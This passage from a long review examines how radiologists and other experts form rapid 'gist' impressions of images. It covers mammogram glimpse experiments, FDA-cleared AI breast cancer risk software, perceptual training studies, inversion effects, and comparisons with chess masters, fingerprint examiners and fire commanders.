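Suppose that 90 of every 10,000 women with clear mammograms will have cancer detected at their next screening, which is the English detection rate. Under the two-bell-curve model, an AUC of 0.555 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2. If a reader flags 991 of the women who will stay healthy, or a tenth of them, the same threshold will flag 12 or 13 of the 90 who will have cancer. Flagging a tenth of all the women at random would catch about 9. The risk is about 1.2% for a flagged woman and just under 0.9% for an unflagged woman, compared with 0.9% for all the women.

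A difference that small can't justify an extra scan for an individual woman or reassure her. Evans and colleagues accept that the signal is too weak for diagnosis and propose treating it as a risk factor, like breast density, that might influence how often a woman is screened. For that, it would have to add information that density, age and family history don't already provide.

### Software that predicts future cancer

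Computer models now make the same kind of prediction from the same kind of image, and some are on the market. On 30 May 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised Allix5, a program from the company Clairity, and created a new class of device for software that predicts future breast cancer risk (FDA, 2025). The program uses the four standard 2D images to calculate a woman's percentage risk of breast cancer over five years. It is not for detecting cancer, and doctors are supposed to consider its score only after a radiologist has finished reading the mammogram. AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reports the first score at a Boston hospital, using the program's commercial name, Clairity Breast.

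Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026) describes a second product, Mammo Risk, which received clearance in November 2026. It estimates risk over three, four and five years. It is the first product of its kind for 3D mammograms, which more than 90% of American mammography facilities now offer. From January 2027 the American Medical Association will have a billing code for tracking the use of such software. The code is meant to help gather evidence, and insurers have not yet decided whether to pay.

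Innolitics' *Allix5* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence for the first program. Clairity tested it on 77,511 past screening exams from 44,112 women at five American sites that had supplied no training data. The AUC for cancer within five years was 0.70, and the target was a lower confidence limit above 0.64, a figure based on traditional risk models. The 0.70 includes cancers that radiologists caught at the time of the exam. Without them, the AUC was 0.66 overall, 0.68 for White women, 0.63 for Black women, and 0.64 or 0.65 within each of three age bands.

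The summary also reports that, excluding current cancers, the share of women who developed cancer ranged from 0.6% in the lowest tenth of predicted risk to 5.7% in the highest. The highest tenth therefore contained about 22% of the future cancers. A half-second glimpse with an AUC of 0.555 would place about 14% of them in its highest tenth, and chance would place 10%.

The program overestimated the risk for that highest tenth, predicting 8.7% on average, so its label warns doctors to be cautious about scores above 5%. The FDA did not consider the overestimate very harmful, since American guidelines typically recommend extra screening or prevention at much lower risks, such as 1.7% or 3%. Clairity could not show that the program works for women with breast implants.

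Comparing 0.66 with 0.555 is unfair to the radiologists, because the program had four images and no time limit. The program's study also counted a cancer as current, and excluded it, only if a radiologist had flagged the mammogram and a biopsy confirmed the cancer within 90 days. Cancers that radiologists had overlooked therefore counted as future ones, which makes the program's task more like a mixture of Brennan's two kinds of prior. Brennan's readers would have had an AUC of about 0.60 on an even mixture of the two. However, the program's result comes from a whole screening population, with over 1,200 exams followed by cancer, while the glimpse results come from a few dozen hand-picked women.

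### Whether people and programs use the same signal

Radiologists and software can both get some information about future cancer from a clear mammogram, but this does not show that they use the same information. Density, age, faint early tumours and widespread texture could all contribute, in different proportions for each. The FDA's summary describes Allix5 as a deep learning model trained on screening mammograms from 22 sites, which does not tell us what it responds to. The Allix5 validation study had no human readers, and the glimpse experiments did not compare readers with risk software.

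Some indirect evidence supports an overlap. The neural networks that Makino and colleagues tested relied on fine detail scattered across the breast, and fine detail also kept radiologists' scores high in the 2016 filtering experiment. But both the networks and the radiologists were looking for existing cancers. A direct test would have radiologists glimpse the same clear mammograms that a program has scored. If, among images with equal scores, their ratings still separated women who later developed cancer from women who stayed healthy, the radiologists would be picking up something that the program misses.

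The timing of the signal may also help to identify it. Gotkine and Sohrabi report in *AI-Based Risk Scores From Screening Mammograms Predict Cancer Risk* (2026) that computer risk scores rise from one screening to the next in women who develop cancer and stay level in women who don't. A fixed trait of the tissue would not produce a rise, so the software must be responding at least partly to something that develops. Each glimpse experiment used prior mammograms from a single time, two years before diagnosis in Brennan's and three in Evans's, and the readers and women differed between them, so they can't show whether the signal in a glimpse also grows.

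## How the ability is learned

Radiologists can get a first impression from an image shown briefly, but people with no medical training score at or barely above chance on the same images. Radiologists must therefore have learned the skill, although nobody teaches it and they do not normally practise on half-second images. In *What Makes up the Gist of Abnormality in Mammograms?* (2024), Evans and Kyle-Davidson describe mammograms as a special class of scene and say that radiologists have tuned their vision to its regularities.

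If radiologists learn the look of a diseased breast as everyone learns the look of a bookshop, they should not need a list of features. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, propose that many labelled examples are enough. This is a form of statistical learning, in which repeated exposure makes people sensitive to recurring patterns that nobody has pointed out. The labels matter because mammograms differ in ways that have little to do with cancer, and exposure alone does not show which differences are signs of it.

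A reader could learn the range of normal tissue and sense when an image falls outside it, which is how the schemas in Kundel and Nodine's model work, or could learn the look of disease itself. Screening gives far more practice with normal tissue because cancer is so rare. Trainees can also state explicit facts and rules, such as that a jagged mass is more worrying than a smooth one, but this knowledge does not guarantee perceptual skill. Waite and colleagues describe a study in which students who learned to inspect chest films in a fixed order covered more of each film than untrained students but interpreted the films no better. Some perceptual skill needs no medical knowledge, since pigeons have learned to spot calcifications in small patches of mammogram, though they could not learn to tell harmless masses from suspicious ones.

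### Forty-five minutes with skin tissue

DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, tested whether brief training could teach novices to perceive the gist. Twenty undergraduates learned to sort microscope photographs of skin into five categories: normal, acute inflammation, chronic inflammation, cell injury or repair, and neoplasia (abnormal growth). After each answer, the computer gave the correct category and highlighted any diseased area. It dropped a category once the student had identified it quickly and correctly three times in a row. Training took 45 minutes on average, and students saw about 258 diseased images and 57 normal ones, counting repeats. On 20 new images, they chose the right category 42% of the time, while guessing would give 20%.

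The glimpse test followed immediately. Each student saw 288 images, half of them normal. Each image appeared for 500 ms, followed by a mask of jumbled tissue fragments. Students chose "normal" or "abnormal", then reported whether they knew the answer or were guessing. If they chose "abnormal", they also had to name the type of disease.

The students had a d′ of 1.06. They did about as well on images they had never seen (1.03) as on familiar ones (1.10), so they had not simply memorised the pictures. Their score is close to the 1.2 of the cytologists in the 2013 experiment, but colour photographs of diseased skin may be easier to judge than cervical smears. The students took no glimpse test before training, and there was no untrained comparison group, so part of the 1.06 may not be due to the training.

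When the students had correctly called an image abnormal, they named the type of disease correctly 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So their glimpse sometimes gave them a little information about the type of disease as well as its presence.

### Guessing and knowing

Students reported guessing on 45% of their normal-or-abnormal answers. Their d′ was 0.68 on the guesses and 1.44 when they said they knew. DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that students had at least two kinds of signal, one conscious and one not, and that this may explain why researchers disagree about whether the gist includes a location.

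A single kind of signal could produce much the same result. In signal detection theory, each image yields one amount of evidence, and students could say "know" when that evidence is far from their threshold and "guess" when it is close. With an overall d′ of 1.06 and 45% guesses, an unbiased observer would then have a d′ of about 0.44 when guessing and 1.66 when knowing. The students' two scores were closer together than that, as they would be if people judged their own confidence imperfectly. Scoring above chance while feeling unsure therefore doesn't prove that there is a separate unconscious process.

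Students who needed fewer normal images to reach the learning target did better on the glimpse test when they said they knew the answer. The number of normal images they needed accounted for 44% of the differences in their scores on those answers, while the number of diseased images made no difference. DiGirolamo and colleagues take this as support for Kundel and Nodine's idea of a normal template and suggest that trainees should learn normal images first.

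That advice goes further than the evidence. The students who saw the most normal images did worst, so the benefit did not come from seeing more of them. Students who learned normal tissue quickly may have been better with this material to begin with. Neither measure of learning predicted scores on the guessed answers, which DiGirolamo and colleagues offer as further evidence of two processes. But with only 20 students, a correlation of 0.66 for one set of answers and 0.3 or less for the other could differ by chance. To test the advice, experimenters would have to assign some trainees to learn normal images first and others to learn a mixture.

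### Nine sessions with mammograms

The students in that experiment learned the names of diseases and saw where the disease was. After each mammogram, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans told their trainees only whether the answer was correct and whether the image was normal or abnormal.

Nineteen adults without medical training began the study and 15 finished. In each of nine online sessions, they rated 720 single-breast mammograms from 0 to 100, for a total of about 6,500 images, as many as in 1,600 standard four-image examinations. The images showed healthy women's breasts, obvious cancers, subtle cancers, and breasts with no visible lesion. Those in the last group were either opposite a breast with cancer or imaged one to six years before a cancer appeared. Trainees could view each image for up to 2.5 seconds at first, and this limit fell as their scores improved. Before training, after it,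 and again 7 to 10 days later, they took a test of 200 other mammograms, each shown for 500 ms with no feedback.

| Test | d′ | AUC | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.27 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| After nine sessions | 0.38 | 0.59 | −0.36 |
| 7 to 10 days later | 0.26 | 0.57 | −0.28 |

The rise in d′ was not significant (p = 0.077 across the three tests), and the AUC hardly changed. Only the criterion clearly changed, as trainees became more willing to call an image abnormal. Raat and colleagues suggest that the trainees may have been trying to avoid missing cancers. A simpler explanation is that 60% of the training images were abnormal, and someone who can barely tell normal images from abnormal ones will be right more often by favouring the more common answer.

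Raat and colleagues then separated the nine trainees whose d′ tended to rise over the nine sessions from the six whose d′ tended to fall. The nine "learners" improved their d′ by 0.21 between the first test and the second (p = 0.009), but about a week later it was only 0.07 above its starting value.

Nine out of 15 is about what coin tosses would give. To check that the split did not create the improvement, Raat and colleagues simulated people who answered at random, and the simulated learners did not improve between tests. But real people have good and bad days, and trainees took the first test just before their first training session and the second just after their last. Someone who was tired on the first day and alert on the last would probably count as a learner, and would improve on the test, without having learned anything.

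On images without a visible lesion, the learners reached a d′ of 0.57 after training. Raat and colleagues point out that radiologists in the 2016 study scored 0.59 on the breast opposite one with cancer. However, the learners were already above chance on images without a visible lesion before training, and the two studies used different images. The prior mammograms in the training study came from a different collection than the normal ones. If the two collections looked even slightly different, feedback would have taught the learners to call images from one of them abnormal.

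After training, the learners still did clearly worse than radiologists on visible cancers. They averaged 0.43 over all types of image, while radiologists in similar experiments scored between 0.88 and 1.14 on obvious and subtle lesions. For an unbiased observer, these scores correspond to 59% correct for the learners and roughly 67% to 72% for the radiologists.

### What the feedback has to contain

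Raat and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a lack of continued practice. This fits the finding that radiologists' glimpse scores correlate with how many cases they have read recently. The kind of feedback may matter too.

*Visual perceptual learning of mammographic lesions* (Frank, 2020) describes an experiment with 72 college-age volunteers with no medical experience. Half practiced detecting calcifications and half practiced detecting architectural distortions. Within each half, 12 people got no feedback, 12 were told only whether they were right, and 12 were also shown where the lesion was. Being told whether they were right was enough for people to improve with calcifications. With distortions, which are more complex, they improved only if they were also shown the location. With both kinds of lesion, only the people who had been shown locations kept their skill for six months.

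The trainees in Raat's study were never shown where the lesions were, which may be why their small gain faded. But the part of the gist that most interests researchers has no location. A mammogram of the breast opposite a cancer contains no lesion to highlight, so the only possible feedback is a label for the whole image.

Novices learn to detect visible lesions much faster. In Hegdé's *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, people learned from labelled examples, as neural networks do. They studied mammograms with obvious abnormalities, with no time limit, and reached a d′ of about 2.5 after some 600 images. They learned better when they could look at the image again after feedback. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* (Sha, Toh and colleagues, 2020), novices chose which of two chest films contained a tumour and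 marked its position. After four sessions they had also improved on new films, where people who had trained on 30 images shown six times each did about as well as people who had trained on 60 images shown three times each.

Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017) note in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* that residents usually learn to read X-rays by rules, without seeing many examples of one problem together or getting immediate, reliable feedback on each. They compare reading an X-ray with telling a man's face from a woman's, which almost everyone does well but hardly anyone can fully explain.

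### Turning the image upside down

The comparison with faces has also led to experiments with upside-down images. People are thought to perceive a face as a whole rather than feature by feature, and turning a picture upside down makes faces much harder to recognise but affects most other objects less. If radiologists come to see medical images in a similar way, turning the images upside down should impair their performance but have little effect on novices.

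Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, showed chest X-rays to 16 radiologists and 18 final-year medical students. At 200 ms, the radiologists did better than chance on both upright and inverted films, but better on the upright ones. At 500 ms, they improved on the upright films, to a d′ of about 1.5, but not on the inverted ones. The students did no better than chance throughout.

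In a second experiment, a red star marked a spot for one second before the film appeared, and participants had to decide whether a nodule was there. Radiologists still beat students, but by less, and neither inversion nor extra time made a difference to either group. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that experts use the whole image to form an overall impression but not to identify a single nodule. A nodule is also round and looks much the same upside down, so they would like to see the experiment repeated with more complex lesions.

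The benefit of the extra 300 ms is less certain than it looks. Each duration had its own set of films, and the 500 ms films always came first, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty. An earlier study by Oestmann's group, with only three readers, found that more time helped with inverted films too.

*Inversion effects in the expert classification of mammograms and faces* (Chin, Evans and colleagues, 2018) tested 11 radiologists with an average of 18 years' experience and 10 residents with an average of three. Each person saw mammograms of 20 pairs of breasts, half with a subtle cancer, once upright and once inverted. Each exposure lasted one second because 250 ms gave unreliable results in a pilot. As a comparison, the same people judged whether faces shown for half a second were happy or neutral.

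| Readers | Images | d′ upright | d′ inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced radiologists | Mammograms | 1.25 | 0.99 |
| Residents | Mammograms | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Experienced radiologists | Faces | 2.50 | 1.36 |
| Residents | Faces | 2.18 | 1.33 |

Chin and colleagues conclude that experience teaches radiologists to process mammograms holistically. Inverting the mammograms made the experts significantly worse, but the loss was small, about a quarter of their loss with inverted faces. Their hit rate fell from 55% to 52% and their false alarm rate rose from 15% to 18%. With ten normal and ten abnormal pairs, each change amounts to about a third of an image per reader. More than half of the difference between the groups comes from the residents, who scored better with inverted mammograms than with upright ones. That improvement was not significant, and the holistic account does not predict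 it.

The upright scores are more informative about learning. Experts and residents caught almost the same share of the cancers (55% and 52%), but residents raised false alarms on 35% of the normal pairs and experts on only 15%. This suggests that practice had mainly taught the experts what normal looks like, in line with the result for skin tissue. It isn't proof, because the experts were also more cautious. If they had answered "abnormal" as readily as the residents did, some of their advantage would have appeared as more cancers caught.

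Chin and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Harley's group cut chest X-rays into 25 squares and shuffled them. Experts who saw each film for 500 ms had a d′ of 1.23 with intact films and 1.09 with shuffled ones, so most of their skill did not depend on the normal layout of the chest.

These results weaken the comparison with faces but not the gist account. Recognising a face depends heavily on how its parts are arranged, whereas a statistic such as the spread of grey levels is the same upside down. If radiologists respond to the texture of the breast, inversion should barely affect their performance, as in Chin's experiment. Inversion may also hurt performance simply because experts have hardly ever seen these images upside down. Bilalić and colleagues accept this possibility and recommend a more direct test, which measures how hard it is to ignore one half of an image while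 judging the other.

### Brain imaging

The fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, responds more strongly to faces than to everyday objects. The right fusiform face area also responds to things people are expert in, including cars, birds and chess positions. *Holistic processing only?* (2021), by Kok, Sorger and colleagues, reviews earlier studies in which this area's activity differed between upright and inverted X-rays in radiologists but not in medical students, and rose with diagnostic skill.

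Kok and colleagues scanned the brains of 17 radiologists in training and 11 laypeople while they diagnosed 66 chest X-rays, first from a two-second view and later from a ten-second one. They found tentative signs that the area was more active in the trainees, mainly during the short views, but its activity did not correlate with diagnostic accuracy. The short view was more than a glimpse, since two seconds leaves time to search, and the long view always repeated a film people had already seen.

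In other scans, the area responded as strongly to shuffled X-rays as to intact ones, which makes it doubtful that its activity reflects seeing the image as a whole. Studies of the brain at rest disagree about which side differs between radiology interns and other people. *Visual expertise modulates baseline brain activity* reports a difference in the right fusiform gyrus, and *Visual expertise modulates resting-state brain network dynamics in radiologists* reports one in the left. None of this work has shown what the brain computes during a glimpse, and *A review and perspective on the neural basis of radiological expertise* (2023) describes the mechanism as largely unexplored.

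### Training for qualified readers

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have trained radiologists on glimpses and then measured their performance in ordinary reading. Several studies have tested ordinary practice with feedback or large sets of cases. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 readers studied 3,000 cases on their own, and their accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2%. The 18 radiology residents improved from 69.9% to 74.2%, while the readers from other departments did not improve significantly.

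Experienced readers can also learn a new type of image this way. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports on 43 mammogram readers who interpreted 125 shortened MRI scans and learned the true outcome after each one. Those who did not read breast MRI in their jobs found 82% of the cancers, compared with 84% for those who did. The readers had also received some teaching beforehand, so the result does not show how much the feedback contributed.

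Only *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* links practice cases to clinical results. It tracked the yearly cancer detection rates of 41 screening readers before and after they began taking standard test sets. Detection rates rose more among readers with higher test sensitivity (r = 0.69) and lower test specificity (r = −0.53). The second correlation suggests that some readers may have found more cancers by recalling more women. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the test sets caused the change.

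## Fast expert judgement in other fields

If radiologists learn the gist of a mammogram from thousands of labelled examples, people who work with other material should be able to learn something similar. Experts in many fields do judge quickly and well, but in different ways, and some of the most famous cases of expert intuition have little in common with a half-second look at a mammogram.

### Prostate scans and 3D breast images

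The experiments closest to the mammogram work use other kinds of scan. Multiparametric MRI of the prostate produces several kinds of image. T2-weighted images show anatomy, while others show how freely water moves through the tissue, and cancer tends to restrict that movement. In *Rapid perceptual processing in two- and three-dimensional prostate images*, Treviño, Turkbey and colleagues (2020) showed single images for 500 ms to readers experienced with these scans. The readers could detect lesions in every kind of image, and they could also locate them.

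In practice, the radiologist scrolls through each set as a stack of slices. Treviño and colleagues played T2-weighted stacks as short films, showing each slice for 48, 96 or 144 ms, so a stack of 25 slices would last between 1.2 and 3.6 seconds. Experienced readers could still detect and locate lesions.

The readers' success at locating prostate lesions contrasts with the 2013 mammogram experiment, in which radiologists' clicks were no better than chance. The prostate is small and always in the middle of the picture, so a single fixation may take in more of it than of a breast. The result fits Kundel and Nodine's model, in which the first impression includes a place to look. It is weak evidence for a signal without a location, because readers who can point to a lesion may have seen the lesion itself.

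Wu, D'Ardenne and colleagues (2019), in *Gist processing in digital breast tomosynthesis*, tested whether radiologists could detect abnormalities in 3D breast images without locating them. Sixteen radiologists watched films of single breasts, each lasting 1.5 seconds on average. They marked the most likely position of a lesion on a blank outline, then rated the case from 1 (certainly normal) to 6 (certainly recall). They told normal from abnormal cases better than chance, even when they could not locate the lesion. Radiologists with more experience of 3D images did better.

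Wu and colleagues conclude that the signal is global. Carrigan's objection to the 2013 experiment applies here too, since a reader who saw a lesion but marked a point just outside it would count as not having located it. Marking may be even harder after a film, because other slices have replaced the one that showed the lesion. Also, 1.5 seconds is long enough for about five fixations. The link with experience is more informative, because it suggests that skill with 2D mammograms does not fully carry over to 3D ones.

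### Blood cells against the clock

Glimpse experiments limit how long people see an image, but not how long they take to rate it. Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018) limited both in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts and novices*. The task was to judge whether a white blood cell was normal or a blast, an immature cell associated with acute leukaemia. The participants were 37 undergraduates and 19 pathologists, ten of whom had not yet finished their four training rotations in blood pathology.

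All participants first practised on 120 labelled trials. In the main task, they judged one cell per trial. In some blocks they had five seconds to answer and were told to be accurate, and in others they had one second and were told to be quick. These limits were based on the response times of three senior specialists, who had taken about one second on a typical cell and almost never more than five.

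| Participants | d′ with 5 seconds | d′ with 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 1.45 | 1.22 |
| Pathologists, fewer than four rotations | 2.22 | 1.86 |
| Pathologists, four or more rotations | 2.73 | 2.50 |

Only the undergraduates did significantly worse under the one-second deadline, but this does not show that expertise protects against time pressure. The undergraduates and the most experienced pathologists each lost 0.23, and the less experienced pathologists lost 0.36. The undergraduates' loss was easier to detect because there were more of them.

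Trueblood and colleagues explain the loss with the diffusion decision model. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts between two boundaries, one for "blast" and one for "not blast". The total drifts towards the correct boundary at an average rate v, with random noise of size s, and the person answers when it reaches either boundary. The distance between the boundaries, a, measures caution. In the simplest version, with a starting point halfway between them,

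probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−va/s²))

average decision time = (a ÷ 2v) × tanh(va ÷ 2s²)

If v = 0.2 and s = 0.1, values chosen only for illustration, a person with a at 0.12 is right 92% of the time and takes 0.25 seconds to decide, on top of the time needed to see the cell and press the key. If a falls to 0.08, the person sees the cell as well as before but decides on less evidence, so accuracy drops to 83% and the decision takes 0.13 seconds.

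The one-second deadline moved the boundaries closer together for both undergraduates and pathologists. The gap between the boundaries measures how much evidence a person requires before giving any answer, whereas the criterion c concerns only the answer "abnormal". In other blocks, a red dot before some cells signalled that a blast was likely, and it was right 65% of the time. The dot slightly moved the starting point towards "blast" in both groups, although Trueblood and colleagues had thought that pathologists might ignore such a weak hint.

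The scores would probably be lower in a real laboratory. The study used only cells on which the three specialists agreed, which excluded 207 of the 840 candidates. The participants also didn't have to search, because each picture contained one cell. Screening a whole slide takes minutes, and Trueblood and colleagues cite a study in which cutting the time per slide from 5 minutes to 3.7 raised the rate of missed abnormalities from 3.8% to 7.0%.

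Recognising a single cell within a second is a different skill from sensing that a smear looks abnormal. In the theory of two visual pathways, the selective pathway identifies an attended object such as a cell, while gist is supposed to come from the non-selective pathway. The two skills can look alike in experiments because both produce quick answers that the expert may struggle to explain.

### Six "blink" features of a polyp

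An expert's quick impression might be easier to teach if someone could break it down into named features. Debels, Tornai and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Six "blink" features reduces general endoscopist cancer miss rate*, tried this with large, flat-based polyps in the colon. A doctor can remove a benign polyp through the endoscope, but one that already contains invasive cancer may need surgery. Specialists judge the risk using magnification and special lighting, but most doctors who first find these polyps aren't trained in these techniques.

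Debels and colleagues searched the literature for signs of invasion visible from a distance in ordinary white light, and settled on six:

- bleeding before anything has touched the polyp
- a sunken area with a clear edge
- patches redder than the rest of the polyp
- an ulcer
- three or more folds of the bowel wall converging on the polyp, or a fold that the polyp interrupts
- pale yellow speckles in the surrounding lining, known as chicken-skin mucosa

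The study included 165 people from 52 countries, mostly consultant gastroenterologists, with some surgeons, trainees and three medical students. The participants looked at photographs of 20 polyps, seven of them cancers, and gave a first impression of whether each was cancer. They then watched a two-minute video about six features of polyps, judged the same photographs again in a new order, and ticked the features they saw in each.

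| | Before the video | After the video |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 73.4% | 94.3% |
| Specificity | 75.0% | 57.8% |
| d′ (calculated from the two rows above) | 1.30 | 1.78 |
| Criterion c (calculated likewise) | 0.03 | −0.69 |

The share of cancers missed fell from 26.6% to 5.7%, partly because participants became more willing to say "cancer". If they had told the polyps apart no better than before but had called 42% of the benign ones cancer, their sensitivity would still have risen to about 86%. That accounts for 13 of the 21 percentage points of improvement. The other eight reflect better discrimination, though some of those may come from seeing the photographs a second time, since no comparison group looked at them twice without the video.

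Debels and colleagues argue that catching more cancers justifies more false alarms, because a false alarm should lead to a team review or a referral, whereas a missed cancer can lead a doctor to cut out the polyp incompletely and delay proper treatment. Whether they are right depends on how common cancer is, and a third of the polyps in this test were cancers. If one in ten were, the video would help doctors catch 21 more cancers per 1,000 polyps but lead them to flag about 155 more benign polyps. Debels and colleagues did not measure how many extra referrals the lower specificity would cause.

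The participants did not learn to do what radiologists do in a glimpse, although the name "blink" features suggests they did. They had unlimited viewing time, and the features are local, so a person has to attend to a particular spot to see a sunken area or count converging folds. A doctor can name the features, point to them, and learn them from a video in two minutes. By contrast, radiologists can't say what in a mammogram gives them the gist, and they sense it even in tissue that contains no lesion. Novices made almost no lasting gains after nine sessions of trying to learn it.

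Debels and colleagues connect the two through a study by Raat's group, which they say showed that radiologists detect cancer as accurately after a brief exposure as with unlimited time. But the radiologists with unlimited time were told not to search, so the study compared two first impressions. Ordinary reading is far more accurate than either.

The polyp data also suggest that an overall impression contains more information than a list of features. Calling a polyp cancer whenever two or more features were ticked would have given a sensitivity of 78.2% and a specificity of 70.5%, or a d′ of about 1.3. Requiring three or more would have given a d′ of about 1.4, while the participants' own verdicts after the video reached nearly 1.8. They may have weighted the features better than a simple count does, since bleeding, redness and sunken areas each helped to predict cancer after accounting for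 the other features, and the rest added little. They may also have noticed things not on the list, or remembered the photographs.

People can disagree about whether a feature is present even when it has a name. Agreement between participants, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.51 for bleeding and 0.14 for distorted folds. Debels and colleagues think people missed cancers mainly because they failed to notice the features. This is hard to check because, according to their text, participants ticked features much less often for missed cancers than for detected ones, but their table gives identical figures for both.

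### What a chess master sees in five seconds

Chess is psychologists' standard example of expert perception. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud as they chose a move. Stronger players did not consider many more moves than weaker ones, but they found good moves sooner. De Groot then showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. The best players placed over 90% of the pieces correctly, and an ordinary club player about half.

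Chase and Simon (1973) tested whether chess masters simply have better memories by comparing real positions with the same number of pieces scattered at random. After seeing a real position for five seconds, a master put back about 16 pieces, a good club player 8 and a beginner 4. With random positions, the master did no better than the others. Chase and Simon concluded that a master's short-term memory is as small as anyone's, with room for about five items, but that each item is a *chunk*, a familiar group of pieces that the master recognises as a unit. Five chunks can cover 20 pieces or more.

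Chase and Simon also filmed players copying a position that stayed in view, to find out where one chunk ended and the next began. Pieces that a player placed after a single glance usually followed one another within two seconds, and a longer pause meant that the player had looked again. Chase and Simon then applied the two-second rule to pauses in recall from memory. The rule could have been an artifact of their equipment, and they tested only three players. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later study that used different equipment, found the same relation between pauses and groups of pieces. It also found that masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 experiment had.

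Chunks of that size led to a revision of the theory. In the revised version, a master who recognises a familiar type of position may recall a *template*, a large pattern with some pieces fixed and open slots for pieces that vary from game to game. In one later experiment, players mostly put back no more than three chunks, and masters working on a computer display put back groups of up to 15 pieces.

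Strong players usually keep a small memory advantage even on random boards, as the title of the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo: Superior expert memory for random domain-relevant material* indicates. A random board will contain a few familiar groups of pieces by chance, and someone who knows tens of thousands of such groups is more likely to notice one.

Chunks should also allow a master to take in more of the board at each fixation. Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001) measured this in *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*. The board flickered, and one piece changed between flickers until the player spotted it. A computer tracked the player's eyes and showed the pieces clearly only inside a window around the point of gaze. The experimenters varied the window's size to find the player's visual span, the smallest window that did not slow the player down.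 Experts had a far larger span than weaker players on real positions, but not on random ones. Sheridan and Reingold modelled their proposed test of radiologists on this experiment.

In a second task, players had to decide whether a king on a board of nine squares was in check. Experts made fewer fixations, and more of them fell between pieces. De Winter and colleagues (2023) describe the same pattern in players choosing a move, who look at the crucial pieces and the empty squares between them.

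Chess perception is closer to the holistic model of radiology than to gist. A chunk consists of particular pieces on particular squares, and the master can report them one by one. Masters recall less of a mirror-image position, which suggests that they remember patterns together with their places on the board. A radiologist's gist signal, by contrast, can come without any location, and turning mammograms upside down barely reduces it. The recall task shows a position for five seconds, which is enough for 15 to 20 fixations, so it measures how much an expert gathers in a short search rather than in a glimpse.

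Recognition can also mislead a chess player. In 2008, Merim Bilalić, whose group later ran the experiment with upside-down chest X-rays, found that experts who spotted a well-known way to force checkmate often missed a shorter one. The players said they were still looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first idea. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The mechanisms and boundary conditions of the Einstellung effect in chess*, also tracked players' eyes as they solved problems in which a familiar solution can keep players from finding a better one.

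### Fingerprint examiners

A fingerprint examiner decides whether a crime-scene mark, often smudged or partial, came from the same person as a known print. In 2011 Jason Tangen, Matthew Thompson and Duncan McCarthy tested 37 qualified examiners and 37 novices on prints whose sources the researchers knew. The examiners recognised 92% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched fewer than 1% of the pairs that looked alike but came from different people. The novices recognised 75% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 55% of the lookalikes. These figures give a d′ of about 3.9 for the examiners and 0.5 for the novices, a much wider gap than in any glimpse experiment with mammograms.

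That experiment did not show how much of the print an examiner needs. In a 2014 study, Thompson and Tangen took information away. Examiners still did impressively well when the prints had artificial noise added, and turning the prints upside down made no difference to their accuracy. Thompson and Tangen also showed the two prints of a pair five seconds apart, so that examiners had to compare the second with a memory of the first. The examiners could still tell matches from close non-matches, although they became more reluctant to declare a match.

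In 2005, Thomas Busey and John Vanderkolk showed fingerprint examiners and novices a fragment of a print for only one second, followed by a mask. After a short or long delay, they asked which of two prints the fragment had come from. Examiners were more accurate than novices and remembered more over the longer delay. When noise covered the test prints, examiners also benefited more than novices from seeing a whole print instead of half of one, which is consistent with their combining information from across the print.

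The lack of an inversion effect fits the job, since a mark can be found at any angle. It also shows that experts can take in a complicated pattern quickly without processing it the way people process faces. Fingerprint examiners compare two patterns for a match, whereas mammogram readers judge whether one pattern belongs to a broad category. An average over the whole print would not help examiners much, because different people's prints have similar overall textures.

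### Fire commanders and recognition-primed decisions

The psychologist Gary Klein studied decisions based on much more than a picture. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. They expected the commanders to have weighed two options, since time was too short for more. The commanders usually said they had thought of only one. Most of their decisions had taken less than a minute.

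Klein calls his explanation the recognition-primed decision model. The commander first recognises the situation as a familiar type, and so knows what can be achieved, which signs to watch, what should happen next and what people normally do in such a case. If events then depart from these expectations, the commander has probably misjudged the situation, and looks for more information or withdraws.

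If the situation still makes sense, the commander imagines carrying out the usual action in this place. If it works, the commander gives the order. If it nearly works, the commander adjusts it, and if it fails, the commander imagines the next most typical action. The commander takes the first option that will do, without comparing it with others that might be better.

Klein's best-known story illustrates the role of expectations in the model. A lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for a small fire. He felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor they had been standing on collapsed soon afterwards, because the main fire was in a basement he did not know existed. He could not explain his decision at the time and put it down to extrasensory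 perception.

In another story, a rescue commander had to lift a semi-conscious woman from the metal supports of a road sign beneath an overpass. He imagined fitting one kind of harness, saw that raising her into it could hurt her back, and rejected it. He rejected a second kind for the same reason. Then he pictured sliding a firefighter's belt under her, which required lifting her only an inch or so, and chose that. The belt was made for bigger people and she began to slip out of it, but a crew with a ladder had by then arrived below and caught her. Mental simulation had led him to a workable plan, but it had not shown him that the belt was too big for her.

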